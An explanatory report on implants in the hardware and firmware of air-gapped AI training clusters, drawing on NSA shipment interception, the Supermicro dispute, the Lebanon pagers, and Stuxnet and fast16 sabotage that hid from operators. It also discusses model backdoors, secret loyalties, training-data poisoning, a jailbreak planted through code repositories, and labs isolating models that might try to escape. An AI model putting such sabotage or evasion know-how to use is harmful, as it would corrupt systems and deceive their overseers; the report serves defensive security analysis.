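# Hardware and firmware implants inside air-gapped AI clusters

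## The parts of an AI cluster, the air gap and the argument about implants

An implant is a malicious change to a device's hardware or firmware that gives an outsider some control over the device. Firmware is low-level software stored in a device that runs before and beneath the operating system, so a change to it can survive a reinstallation of the operating system and all the software on top. An AI training cluster, a group of connected servers used to train a model, contains many devices with firmware. The company that runs the cluster usually designs few of these parts, and other firms build and ship them and supply their updates.

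One way to protect a cluster is an air gap, which means the cluster has no network connection to the outside world. It keeps outsiders from connecting to the machines, but it does not undo a change that someone made to a machine before it arrived. Security writers call such a change a pre-positioned implant, because the attacker installs it before needing it. An implant that steals data has to get the data out of the building, but one that sabotages the cluster doesn't need to send anything out, so isolation may change the danger from implants more than it removes it. Whether that is right depends largely on what the devices in a cluster do and what each of them can access.

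### One training step

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that it learns in training. Training changes the weights a little at a time, and each small change is one step:

1. Host processors, the ordinary processors in each server, read a batch of training data from storage, turn it into numbers and pass it to the accelerators.
2. The accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs), run the batch through the model and measure how wrong its predictions are. They then work backwards through the model to compute the gradient, the direction in which the weights should change.
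3. Network cards and switches carry the gradients between servers, and the cluster combines them into one.
4. The accelerators use the combined gradient to update the weights.
5. Every so often the cluster saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state from which the run can resume after a failure.

The combining step matters most for the argument about implants. Suppose the cluster holds N copies of the model, and copy i computes a gradient gᵢ from its own share of the data. The network delivers the average, ḡ = (g₁ + … + g_N)/N, to every copy, and each copy then replaces its weights w with w − ηḡ, where η is a small number called the learning rate. (Working systems also keep running averages of past gradients and split single copies of large models across many accelerators, but neither changes the point.) If one device delivers gᵢ + e instead of gᵢ, averaging divides the error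 by N but spreads it to every copy, so the weights of each copy shift by an extra −ηe/N. The copies still agree with one another afterwards, so comparing them will not reveal the fault.

### The devices and their firmware

Every kind of device in the table runs firmware of its own, separate from the operating system that the cluster's engineers install and watch.

| Device | Part in a training step | Its own firmware |
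|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Computes gradients, holds and updates the weights | Start-up code and small control processors on the card |
| Host processor | Loads data and gives the accelerators their work | Motherboard firmware and the processor's internal code |
| Network card (NIC) | Moves gradients between servers, often directly to and from accelerator memory | Yes |
| Data processing unit (DPU) | Does a NIC's work, and may also handle storage, encryption and network rules | Yes, with a full operating system on top |
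| Switch | Forwards traffic between servers; some types also add gradients together on the way | Yes, usually with an operating system |
| Storage | Holds training data and checkpoints | In each drive, and in the servers that hold the drives |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | None; monitors, restarts and reprograms the server | Yes, often a small operating system |
| Power and cooling controls | None; keep the machines supplied and within safe temperatures | In power supplies, pumps and industrial controllers |

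An implant's position limits what it could do. A NIC handles gradients, so an altered NIC could in principle change them, unless the accelerators protect the data before sending it. A cooling controller doesn't handle gradients, so an altered one could only slow, stop or damage the machines. The BMC takes no part in the arithmetic either, but on many servers it can rewrite other firmware on the same board, and it keeps running while the server is switched off.

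The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, reviewed the common security standards against this kind of machine in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). It found that accelerators, NICs, DPUs, switches and their firmware all enlarge the trusted computing base, the set of components that must behave correctly for anything else to be secure. Few vendors make these parts, so buyers have little leverage to demand better ones. The review singles out BMCs and other management systems because a compromise there can spread across a cluster. It adds that most traffic in a training cluster runs between its own machines, at volumes that may make the usual monitoring infeasible. Defenders who watch only the perimeter would miss nearly all of that traffic, with or without an air gap.

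### What crosses an air gap

People often use the term "air gap" more loosely than its definition suggests. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called "airgap" "an underspecified term" that underplays the trade-offs involved in isolating AI services, which are connected by nature. Even *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting attacks by the most capable states, applies the term to a network that may join several sites over encrypted links.

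An air gap rules out network connections to the outside. A working cluster still needs a good deal from outside:

- new hardware, and spare parts for the devices that fail
- firmware updates and other software
- training data
- staff, contractors and whatever they carry
- electricity and cooling water

Implants can also enter a cluster after it has been air-gapped, through spare parts and firmware updates. Operators of a large cluster replace parts throughout its life, so an altered device can arrive years after the cluster was disconnected. Operators who refuse firmware updates close one of these routes, but they leave unpatched every flaw that researchers have since found in the old version.

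Staff also leave the site, and failed drives may go back to their manufacturer. If the company plans to sell the model, its own engineers will carry the weights across the air gap when training ends. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes a checkpoint as both the recovery mechanism for a long training run and a portable copy of the model. An exit path is any route by which information can leave an isolated site. Some exit paths are covert channels, which send data through something not meant to carry it, such as sound, heat or radio emissions.

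### How isolated frontier training is today

OpenAI moved its training offline in the second half of 2026, after its models had reached the internet without permission. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published that August, describes new controls meant to stop any single compromised workload or supporting service from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that by October all of OpenAI's frontier training ran without live web access, and models in training searched a stored copy of the web.

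OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the current arrangement. According to 日本時事新聞's news report on the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company puts three layers of safeguards around research training. Sandboxes restrict what a model can access, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network and cloud boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

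This setup is much more isolated than an ordinary office network, but it is not air-gapped. Constantin reported that full isolation is not yet possible because running and monitoring tests still requires some outside connections. The isolation also ends when training does. Once a model passes review, OpenAI's staff use it in their daily work, and 日本時事新聞 reported that it can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A thief would then not need to break into the training cluster to find the model.

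OpenAI also designed these controls for a different threat, a model that tries to get out, and the August post does not mention hardware or suppliers. Sandboxes and virtual machines constrain the software inside them, but an implant in a NIC or a BMC runs beneath them. The outer boundary is more useful here, since it should block an implant that simply tries to send data over the internet. But switches, DPUs or servers enforce the rules that make up a boundary of that kind, and the implant could be in one of those devices.

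Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a narrower step. Constantin reported that the company cut live internet access on October 9, 2026 for all its internal evaluations, which are tests of a model. According to the headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the evaluations will stay disconnected until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Neither report extends the measure to training.

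The fully air-gapped frontier cluster is therefore best treated as a plan that companies may adopt. Today's frontier clusters are somewhere between that plan and an ordinary connected data center, so theft from them is easier than it would be with a full air gap.

### Theft and three other harms

Information security sorts harms by whether they damage confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) or availability (keeping the system running). Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply these categories to AI in *AI Integrity*, where stealing weights breaches confidentiality, planting hidden behaviour in a model breaches integrity, and knocking out a data center breaches availability. They judge that the market already takes care of availability, because outages cost money, and that integrity gets the least attention relative to its importance.

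Besides theft, an implant might do three kinds of damage. It might stop a run, which wastes time and money and is noticed by the operators at once. It might degrade the model, leaving the company with something less capable than it paid for. Or it might subvert the model, making it act in the attacker's interest while appearing normal. Banerjee and Aarne call the second kind model sabotage, and include making a model computationally inefficient. An implant that keeps interrupting a run raises costs in much the same way, so the line between stopping a run and sabotage is not sharp.

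Banerjee and Aarne describe forms of subversion that range from crude to sophisticated. The crudest is a steady political slant, which ordinary testing should catch. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The most sophisticated form is a secret loyalty, where the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They thought that models at the time of writing lacked the abilities for this but might soon have them.

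They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect through performance monitoring and benchmarks. That seems right when a model is badly damaged, but doubtful when the damage is slight, because a company training its largest model yet has no undamaged version to compare it with, and a disappointing score has many innocent explanations.

### The argument in steps

1. At least one device in the cluster contains an implant, which an attacker placed there before the gap closed or sent in later with a spare part or an update. This premise needs evidence, both that attackers alter hardware and firmware in this way and that the devices in AI servers are open to it.
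2. The implant can do its work with no further instructions. This needs evidence too. The sabotage malware Stuxnet and fast16 is an obvious place to look for it.
3. Theft succeeds only when the stolen information reaches the attacker, so theft needs an exit path. This is true by definition. How much information a real exit path can carry is a matter for measurement.
4. Stopping a run, degrading a model and subverting it all happen inside the cluster, so none of them needs an exit path. This also follows from the definitions. Whether an implant could in fact do any of them, and do it unnoticed, needs evidence.
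5. Isolation therefore removes most of the risk of theft and leaves the other harms in place, unless an insider or a covert channel gives the implant a way out.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion needs some qualification, because the difficulty of theft depends partly on how much data has to leave the cluster. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, while an encryption key fits in a few dozen bytes. An exit path that is too slow for stealing the model may be fast enough for stealing the key.

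Isolation also hinders the saboteur. An attacker outside the gap cannot see whether the implant works or correct it, and may have had to design it before the victim chose the model or the training software. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. Stopping a training run takes almost no knowledge of the model. Degrading one unnoticed takes more, since the errors must be large enough to matter but small enough to pass for bad luck. Subverting the model takes the most, because the attacker has to move the weights towards a particular behaviour chosen in advance. Subversion does have one advantage for the attacker, because the company itself takes the model out of the cluster and deploys it.

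An attacker who wants to subvert a model may also have an easier route than an implant. Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data (malicious examples slipped in among ordinary ones) above every other way of attacking a model's integrity. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. Training data crosses the air gap by design, so poisoning it requires no implant. If their ranking is right, implants matter mostly for stopping or degrading runs, and are least likely to be used for subversion.

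Banerjee and Aarne concede that states were unlikely to spend heavily on sabotaging AI at the capability levels they considered, when AI was not yet instrumental to weapons development, but they expected this to change. It may be changing already. In August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model could reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's own risk framework. A model with that capability gives a rival government more reason for sabotage than a chatbot does.

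The argument about implants in AI clusters draws on evidence from other kinds of network, other isolated sites, audits of single devices and experiments on models far smaller than the ones at stake. Each piece of evidence can support one premise, but it takes inference to join them. For example, altering a small model through its hardware, in a laboratory and with full knowledge of the set-up, does not show that a device shipped two years earlier could do the same to a frontier training run. The argument does not start from a known implant in an AI training cluster. The executive summary of *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the exploitation of hardware and firmware among the threats to AI data centers but cites no incident. The real attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe used training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public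 code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safety rules.

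## Reports of implants in shipped hardware

Public case reports are the most direct evidence for the argument's first premise, that someone altered a device before it reached the cluster. The strongest reports are supported by the attacker's own documents or by the explosion of thousands of devices, and the weakest is an accusation made without technical evidence.

### The NSA's intercepted shipments

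In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an item from an internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked it. The item, the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), explains how the agency altered equipment on its way to a customer:

1. The agency intercepts a shipment of servers, routers or other network devices bound for a target.
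2. Staff of Tailored Access Operations, its hacking unit, open the packages at a secret location and install a beacon, an implant that contacts the agency later.
3. They repack the devices and send them on.
4. When the beacon calls, the agency uses the device to survey the network and take further control.

The newsletter ranks these operations among the unit's most productive, because they "pre-position access points into hard target networks". In one operation it describes, the NSA altered devices that it knew would join the internet backbone of the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. After several months, a beacon in one of the devices contacted the agency, which then discovered that Syria's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. The NSA had never broken into the mobile network before, and it was soon collecting records of who called whom and from where.

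This is strong evidence because an NSA manager wrote the item for colleagues and had no reason to invent the practice. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) also reproduced a photograph of a team working on a router. Cisco, which made the router, did not dispute the story, and *Cisco slams NSA for intercepting packages en route to customers* (2014) reports that the company denounced the practice. The main weakness is that a proud manager chose the example, so it doesn't show how often such operations failed.

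The Syrian implant was useful because it could signal the NSA. An air gap would have blocked that signal, and the NSA would not have learned about the mobile network. The case shows that a state can place an implant in shipped equipment and wait months for it to make contact, but not that an implant can do anything useful without contact.

*Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014) describes a second leak, from December 2013, of a 50-page catalogue from which NSA staff could order implants and other devices at prices from nothing to $250,000. Many of the implants were changes to firmware. Some sat in the BIOS, the motherboard firmware that starts a computer, and could reload spyware even after someone erased the disk and installed a new operating system. Others altered the firmware of hard drives from four manufacturers. One, for Juniper firewalls, could survive software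 upgrades and, according to the catalogue, the NSA had used it on many targets.

According to Infosec Institute's *A Close Look at the NSA Monitor Catalog*, the catalogue also included implants for Dell and HP servers, which the NSA needed physical access to install. The HP implant communicated by two-way radio. A radio link lets an implant send data out of an air-gapped cluster without using the network, provided the attacker can put a receiver within range.

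A catalogue entry is weaker evidence than a report of an operation, because it shows that the agency offered a tool but usually not that anyone used it. Many of the entries date from 2008, and some of the servers were already off the market when the catalogue leaked. According to WILL's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*, the NSA would not answer Der Spiegel's specific questions. Appelbaum and colleagues found no sign that the manufacturers had helped or even knew. If they didn't know, their denials were honest even though some of their products were compromised.

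### The Supermicro dispute

That makes it hard to weigh the denials of the best-known allegation about servers. On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to motherboards made in China for Supermicro, a Californian server company. The chips allegedly worked through the BMC and gave the attackers a way into the server. Bloomberg wrote that altered boards had reached about 30 organisations, and that Apple and Amazon had themselves found the chips.

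All three companies denied the story in unusually specific terms. Supermicro told its customers and the US financial regulator that it was "technically implausible", according to The Register's *Forgotten that Chinese spy chip story?* (2018). Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that Supermicro also wrote to two senators, saying it had found no malicious hardware and no government agency had contacted it about any. In a post reprinted in ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions*, Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, complained that the reporters had offered no proof. The chief executives of Apple and Supermicro both called for a retraction, and MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract* (2018) quoted the Supermicro chief's complaint that Bloomberg had never produced an affected board.

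Bloomberg did not retract its original story, and in February 2021 it published a sequel. Hackett (2021) was somewhat sceptical of it in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*. The sequel reported that the FBI had begun monitoring a small group of Supermicro employees in 2012. It also quoted several people in the technology industry who said officials had briefed them. According to Data Center Dynamics, one of them, a security executive, said the US Air Force had described the chip to him and that it was "architected onto the final device". Supermicro (2021) called the sequel a mishmash of inaccurate allegations and pointed out that the NSA stood by its doubts from 2018 and could not confirm the new claims.

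The sequel added people willing to talk about the alleged chip, but those who attended briefings had only heard about it. In the eight years since the first report, nobody has publicly shown an altered board. That absence matters more than it would for a firmware implant, because an extra chip stays on the board where anyone can photograph it, and owners of Supermicro servers had good reason to look after the story ran. Bloomberg's defenders can argue that a counterintelligence investigation would keep the boards secret. That might be true, but it would leave outsiders unable to check the claim. Researchers have since found serious flaws in Supermicro's BMC firmware, but these look like ordinary mistakes and don't corroborate the story.

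The allegation is best left out of the case for the first premise, though security writers have sometimes included it. *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020), a white paper for the chip maker Intel, lists public examples of each kind of supply-chain attack. Its only two examples of malicious hardware are Bloomberg's 2018 article and a 2008 academic workshop paper.

### The pagers in Lebanon

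Israel's attack on Hezbollah in September 2024 is the best-established case of supply-chain sabotage. On September 17, thousands of pagers that the Lebanese armed group had given its members exploded almost simultaneously, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged two months later that he had approved the operation.

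The attackers had set themselves up as the supplier, so they did not have to intercept a shipment. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said a Budapest firm, BAC Consulting, had made them under license. Hungary's government said BAC had no factory in Hungary. Intelligence officials later told reporters that BAC was an Israeli front and that other shell companies were behind it.

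Hezbollah's members carried the pagers for months, and the group's checks had found nothing wrong with them. Hezbollah had held the radios for much longer. Former Israeli intelligence officers said on US television that the radio operation had begun about ten years earlier.

The pager case is the closest public parallel to the argument about air gaps. Hezbollah had switched to pagers because it believed that Israel was tracking its mobile phones, and a simple pager receives messages without sending any. The switch closed a path for information to leave, much as an air gap does, but it did not protect Hezbollah against sabotage.

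The pagers needed an outside signal to set them off, which they could receive because pagers are built to receive signals. A server in an air-gapped cluster has no such receiver, so unless the attacker adds one, an implant there would have to act without an outside command. The pager attack was also crude and immediately obvious, so it is good evidence that a saboteur could stop a cluster but not that one could quietly degrade a model.

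### The H20 and location checks on chips

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Here a backdoor means a hidden way into the chip, not hidden behaviour in a model. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had called NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely mature. The regulator published no analysis of an H20.

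NVIDIA denied the charge that August, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It argued that hackers could use them too. Both sides had a motive for their claims, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and NVIDIA wanted to keep selling there. Without public technical evidence, the allegation does not strengthen the first premise.

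One of the US proposals behind it is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to catch chips that smugglers divert to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways the draft would let companies verify a chip's location: facility inspections, company attestations, or signals from the chip itself. The US chip industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them.

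The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules under which companies either track the advanced AI chips they export or monitor inventories of them. The bill is close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

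On November 30, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the US to run its Fleet Intelligence software, though the law does not yet require this (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It estimates their location partly from communication delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

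Such a check uses a chip's response time to put an upper limit on its distance. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply arrives t milliseconds after the question, the chip is at most 100t kilometers away. A late reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the accuracy as about 20 miles at best, citing the think tank CSET, and notes that NVIDIA has set no start date.

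Location-tracking software is not an implant if the customer knowingly installs it and it only reports a location. However, it conflicts with an air gap because a chip needs an outside connection to verify its location this way. An air-gapped cluster outside the US would have to rely on inspections or inventory records, or open a connection for the software. That connection would create a way for data to leave the cluster, and attackers would have reason to alter the software that uses it.

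### Where an alteration can enter

These cases involve four different points of entry. The NSA altered devices during shipping, and the attackers in the Lebanon case ran the supplier. Bloomberg alleged that hardware was changed during manufacture. China's complaint, if true, would most naturally mean that NVIDIA designed the function into its product.

Areno divides the life of a chip into seven stages, from concept to deployment, and notes that the cycle repeats for the component that contains the chip and again for the whole system. The table combines some of these stages and adds repair. Its estimates of difficulty and reach are inferences from who would have to cooperate at each stage and how many devices they handle.

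| Stage | What an attacker could change | What it would take | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Circuits or firmware, through an insider, the design software or a block bought from another firm | Expert knowledge and years of lead time | Potentially every unit sold |
| Chip manufacture and testing | Circuits, or the test results that would expose them | Access to one of a few advanced factories | Whole production runs |
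| Assembly | Components on the board, and the firmware, settings and keys loaded at the factory | A corrupt employee or subcontractor | Batches, perhaps for a single customer |
| Shipping | Components or firmware of the finished device | Knowledge of the shipment, and time alone with it | A few devices for a chosen customer |
| Repair and spare parts | Components or firmware | Someone at the repair firm or parts supplier | A few devices, possibly in a cluster that is already air-gapped |

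Testing only partly closes these routes. Areno notes that trying every input on a chip is statistically impossible in most cases, so a function triggered only by one unusual input will pass. A swapped component may draw a different amount of power, but testers can detect this only if they switch it on, and some stages include only a visual check. Alterations during shipping come after the most extensive tests. Areno also found that many devices ran their firmware without first checking that it was genuine, though that finding dates from 2020.

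Parts can also come from outside the official supply chain. Areno describes factories that secretly make extra units, and scrapped parts that are resold instead of recycled. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that counterfeit chips are entering distribution channels worldwide. Most counterfeiters presumably want money rather than access, but an altered part could enter the same way.

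An attacker who moves to an earlier stage can reach more buyers but is more likely to be discovered. Suppose one board in every thousand from a factory carries an implant, and an AI company buys 5,000 of them. The chance that all 5,000 are clean is 0.999^5000, about 0.7%, so the company is almost certain to receive at least one altered board. One may be enough, because averaging spreads its errors to every copy of the model. But if the factory makes a million boards, other buyers receive most of the 1,000 altered ones. If each altered board has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.999^1000, about 37%.

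Attackers can avoid most of that exposure by choosing specific targets, as they did in both established cases. The NSA picked out individual shipments, and Israel sold to a single customer. An attacker after an AI cluster would probably do the same, so shipping, spare parts and the last steps of assembly are more likely points of entry than the design of a chip that thousands of companies buy.

### Why the count of known cases tells little

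Nobody found the implants in either established case by inspecting a device. The Syrian operation became public because Snowden leaked the newsletter, and the pager implants became known when the pagers exploded. An implant that the victim never notices and no one leaks goes unreported. One that degraded a model only slightly would be especially likely to go unreported. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they can't be used to estimate how many others exist.

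False alarms are just as hard to settle. Even if Supermicro tested a thousand boards and found nothing, a believer could reply that the altered ones went to someone else. Testing cannot rule out a hidden function in the H20, so neither NVIDIA nor its customers can prove that the chip lacks one. Inspecting chips can reduce doubt, but only about the chips inspected. Reports of suspect power inverters raise similar problems.

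Records of where each part came from would help with both problems, but many organisations don't have them. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study, found that 78% of 18 respondents at a workshop had only limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, which includes software and data as well as hardware. With so few respondents, the figure is only a rough indication. The study also lists five notable attacks on the AI supply chain. One involved malware at TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, but none involved an altered device that reached a customer.

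## Recovered sabotage malware from closed sites: Stuxnet and fast16

Unlike the NSA's beacons, an implant in an air-gapped cluster would have to carry all its instructions with it. Stuxnet and fast16, two pieces of malware built to sabotage closed sites, did so. Researchers have recovered and studied the code of both, so the evidence about their purpose is much firmer than most evidence about altered hardware. But both were software, so they bear on the argument's second premise, that an implant can work without further instructions, and not on the first.

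### How Stuxnet got into the plant

Stuxnet targeted Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, and most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. Siemens industrial controllers, small computers without screens or keyboards, operated the valves and motors. The controllers had no internet connection, but the attackers could reach them through the ordinary Windows computers that engineers used to program them.

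The attackers used two main versions of Stuxnet, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013). The earlier one could not spread by itself, so somebody had to install it on an engineer's computer or hand over a USB stick with an infected project file. The 2009 version could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, infers that the attackers had lost direct access to the people or machines that carried the first version.

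Symantec, a security company, traced the later version's route in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). Every copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers had infected these organisations in three waves between June 2009 and May 2010. Langner believes that contractors then unknowingly carried the malware into Natanz.

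A knowing courier may also have delivered Stuxnet. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) reports that a Dutch mole secretly installed it on machines in Iran in the fall of 2007. The date fits the earlier version, which was apparently active by late 2007 according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The code shows that someone had to deliver this version but does not identify who did, so the account of the mole relies on journalism rather than forensic evidence.

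Once inside a site, Stuxnet could carry out its sabotage without outside instructions. Symantec found that the attackers had built in every function it needed because the target computers were unlikely to have internet access. Copies on connected machines reported to outside servers until Iran blocked that traffic in August 2010. Langner points out that the attackers could not have called off the sabotage, because they had no way to disable code already in the controllers.

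### How it changed the speeds and hid the change

The 2009 version attacked the centrifuges' motors. The centrifuges normally turned a little over 1,000 times a second (1,000 hertz). Symantec reconstructed a repeating cycle:

1. Stuxnet watched the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running at normal speeds.
2. It told them to speed up to 1,410 hertz, and after 15 minutes let normal operation resume.
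3. About 27 days later, it told them to slow down to 2 hertz and then return to 1,064, which took 50 minutes.
4. It waited another 27 days and began again with the higher speed.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that the aluminium rotors would fly apart at roughly 1,400 to 1,432 hertz. But the motors accelerated so slowly that they would have reached only 1,324 to 1,381 hertz during Stuxnet's 15-minute speed-up. Vibration might still have broken the rotors at those speeds. Langner thinks the attackers wanted centrifuges to wear out early, because losing hundreds at once would have led Iran's engineers to the cause.

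Langner shows that the earlier of Stuxnet's two versions recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the operators in a loop. This version closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges. Popular accounts, including Planet Money's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, confuse the two versions when they describe Stuxnet replaying normal readings while the centrifuges behaved erratically.

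The speed attack hid itself more simply, by suspending the controller's normal program, which also updated the speed readings in the controller's memory. Any screen that displayed those readings would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. The speed hardly ever changes in normal operation, so a frozen number would have looked right. Stuxnet also replaced a file through which Siemens' programming software communicated with the controllers, so an engineer who inspected a controller's program would not have seen the added code.

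Both versions of Stuxnet could deceive the operators because the readings came through the controller that the attackers had altered. Langner remarks that anyone in the hall without ear protection could have heard the centrifuges slow down and speed up again. AI clusters have a similar weakness because much of what operators know about a device comes from the device's own reports. A separate power meter would give them a check that doesn't depend on those reports, roughly as the sound of the centrifuges could have.

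### What the damage estimates rest on

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Nobody outside Iran has counted the broken machines. Albright and colleagues inferred the number from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors recorded how many cascades were running. In one section of the plant, Iran disconnected the centrifuges in 11 of 18 cascades between November 2009 and the end of January 2010. Inspectors also had cameras, and a February 2011 Washington Post story, summarised by Daily Alert, says that UN officials watched Iran dismantle more than 10% of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges over six months and then bring in hundreds of replacements.

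These centrifuges often broke without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA put the failure rate at up to 10% a year, so the plant lost roughly as many in a few months as it would normally lose in a year. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for the losses, but they also considered bad parts or poor assembly, and they could not confirm that the plant used the motor controls Stuxnet targeted.

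Others doubt that Stuxnet achieved much. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that it may have benefited Iran on balance. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Langner estimated a setback of two years, but he wrote that nobody knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected. The growing stockpile makes it implausible that Stuxnet crippled Iran's enrichment program, but it doesn't rule out a delay, since Iran might have produced more without Stuxnet.

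When malware imitates ordinary breakdowns, the damage it causes is hard to establish. Researchers studying Stuxnet had the code, inspectors' records and camera footage, and they still disagree about the damage. An AI company that suspected sabotage because of a disappointing training run would probably have much less evidence.

### How fast16 falsified simulations

fast16 attacked calculations, so it is a closer parallel to tampering with AI training. Its components date from 2005, but hardly anyone outside intelligence agencies knew of it until 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked an NSA tool that mentioned its name. Someone uploaded a copy to a public malware database later that year, and almost no antivirus program flagged it. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), published in April, was the first public analysis.

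A driver, software that runs inside the core of Windows, carried out the sabotage. It intercepted programs as Windows read them from the disk. If a program had been built with Intel's compiler, the driver compared the program's code with 101 patching rules, each of which described a short pattern of instructions and what to do on finding it. The driver changed only the copy in memory, so anyone who compared the file on the disk with a clean original would have found no difference.

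Most of the rules diverted the program to code that fast16 had added. SentinelLABS highlighted one purely arithmetic block of this code, which scaled values in three of the program's internal arrays. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis from the same month, explains the block's logic. The code monitored a simulation until it had progressed far enough, then left values in one range unchanged, gradually reduced those in a second, and returned a fixed result for those in a third.

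SentinelLABS and Reversemode could not tell which physical process was involved. Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May 2026, showed that the tampering began only in full-scale simulations of high-explosive detonations, and only after the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uncompressed uranium has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion bomb. An engineer simulating a car crash with the same program would have got correct results.

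In one method Symantec describes, fast16 reduced the reported pressure linearly, from its true value at a density of 30 to 1% of that value at 60. Engineers would have seen about 97% of the true pressure at a density of 31 and 90% at 33. David Albright, the physicist who co-wrote the Natanz estimate, told Zetter Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual. The error passes 5% at a density of about 31.5, so they might have noticed something wrong in simulations that went well beyond that density. Symantec also thinks an expert could have spotted inconsistencies, because fast16 changed some outputs but not related ones.

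It is less clear what the engineers would have concluded. According to Zetter Zero Day, the low pressures made sound designs look like failures. In Symantec's test, the simulated material compressed more than it should have, which might make a design look better than it was. Symantec leaves open which mistake the engineers would have made. Albright doubts that the errors would have reached a finished device. He expects that they wasted time and damaged morale, but no public evidence shows fast16's actual effect.

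### The same wrong answer on every machine

An engineer who distrusts a result can run the calculation again on another computer. SentinelLABS points out that this would have exposed fast16, so its makers designed it to copy itself to other Windows machines on the same network, using ordinary file sharing and administrator access. A second computer would then give "the exact same wrong answer," as Planet Money's hosts put it. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, the company behind SentinelLABS, told the hosts he thought the managers would have blamed their scientists before blaming the computers.

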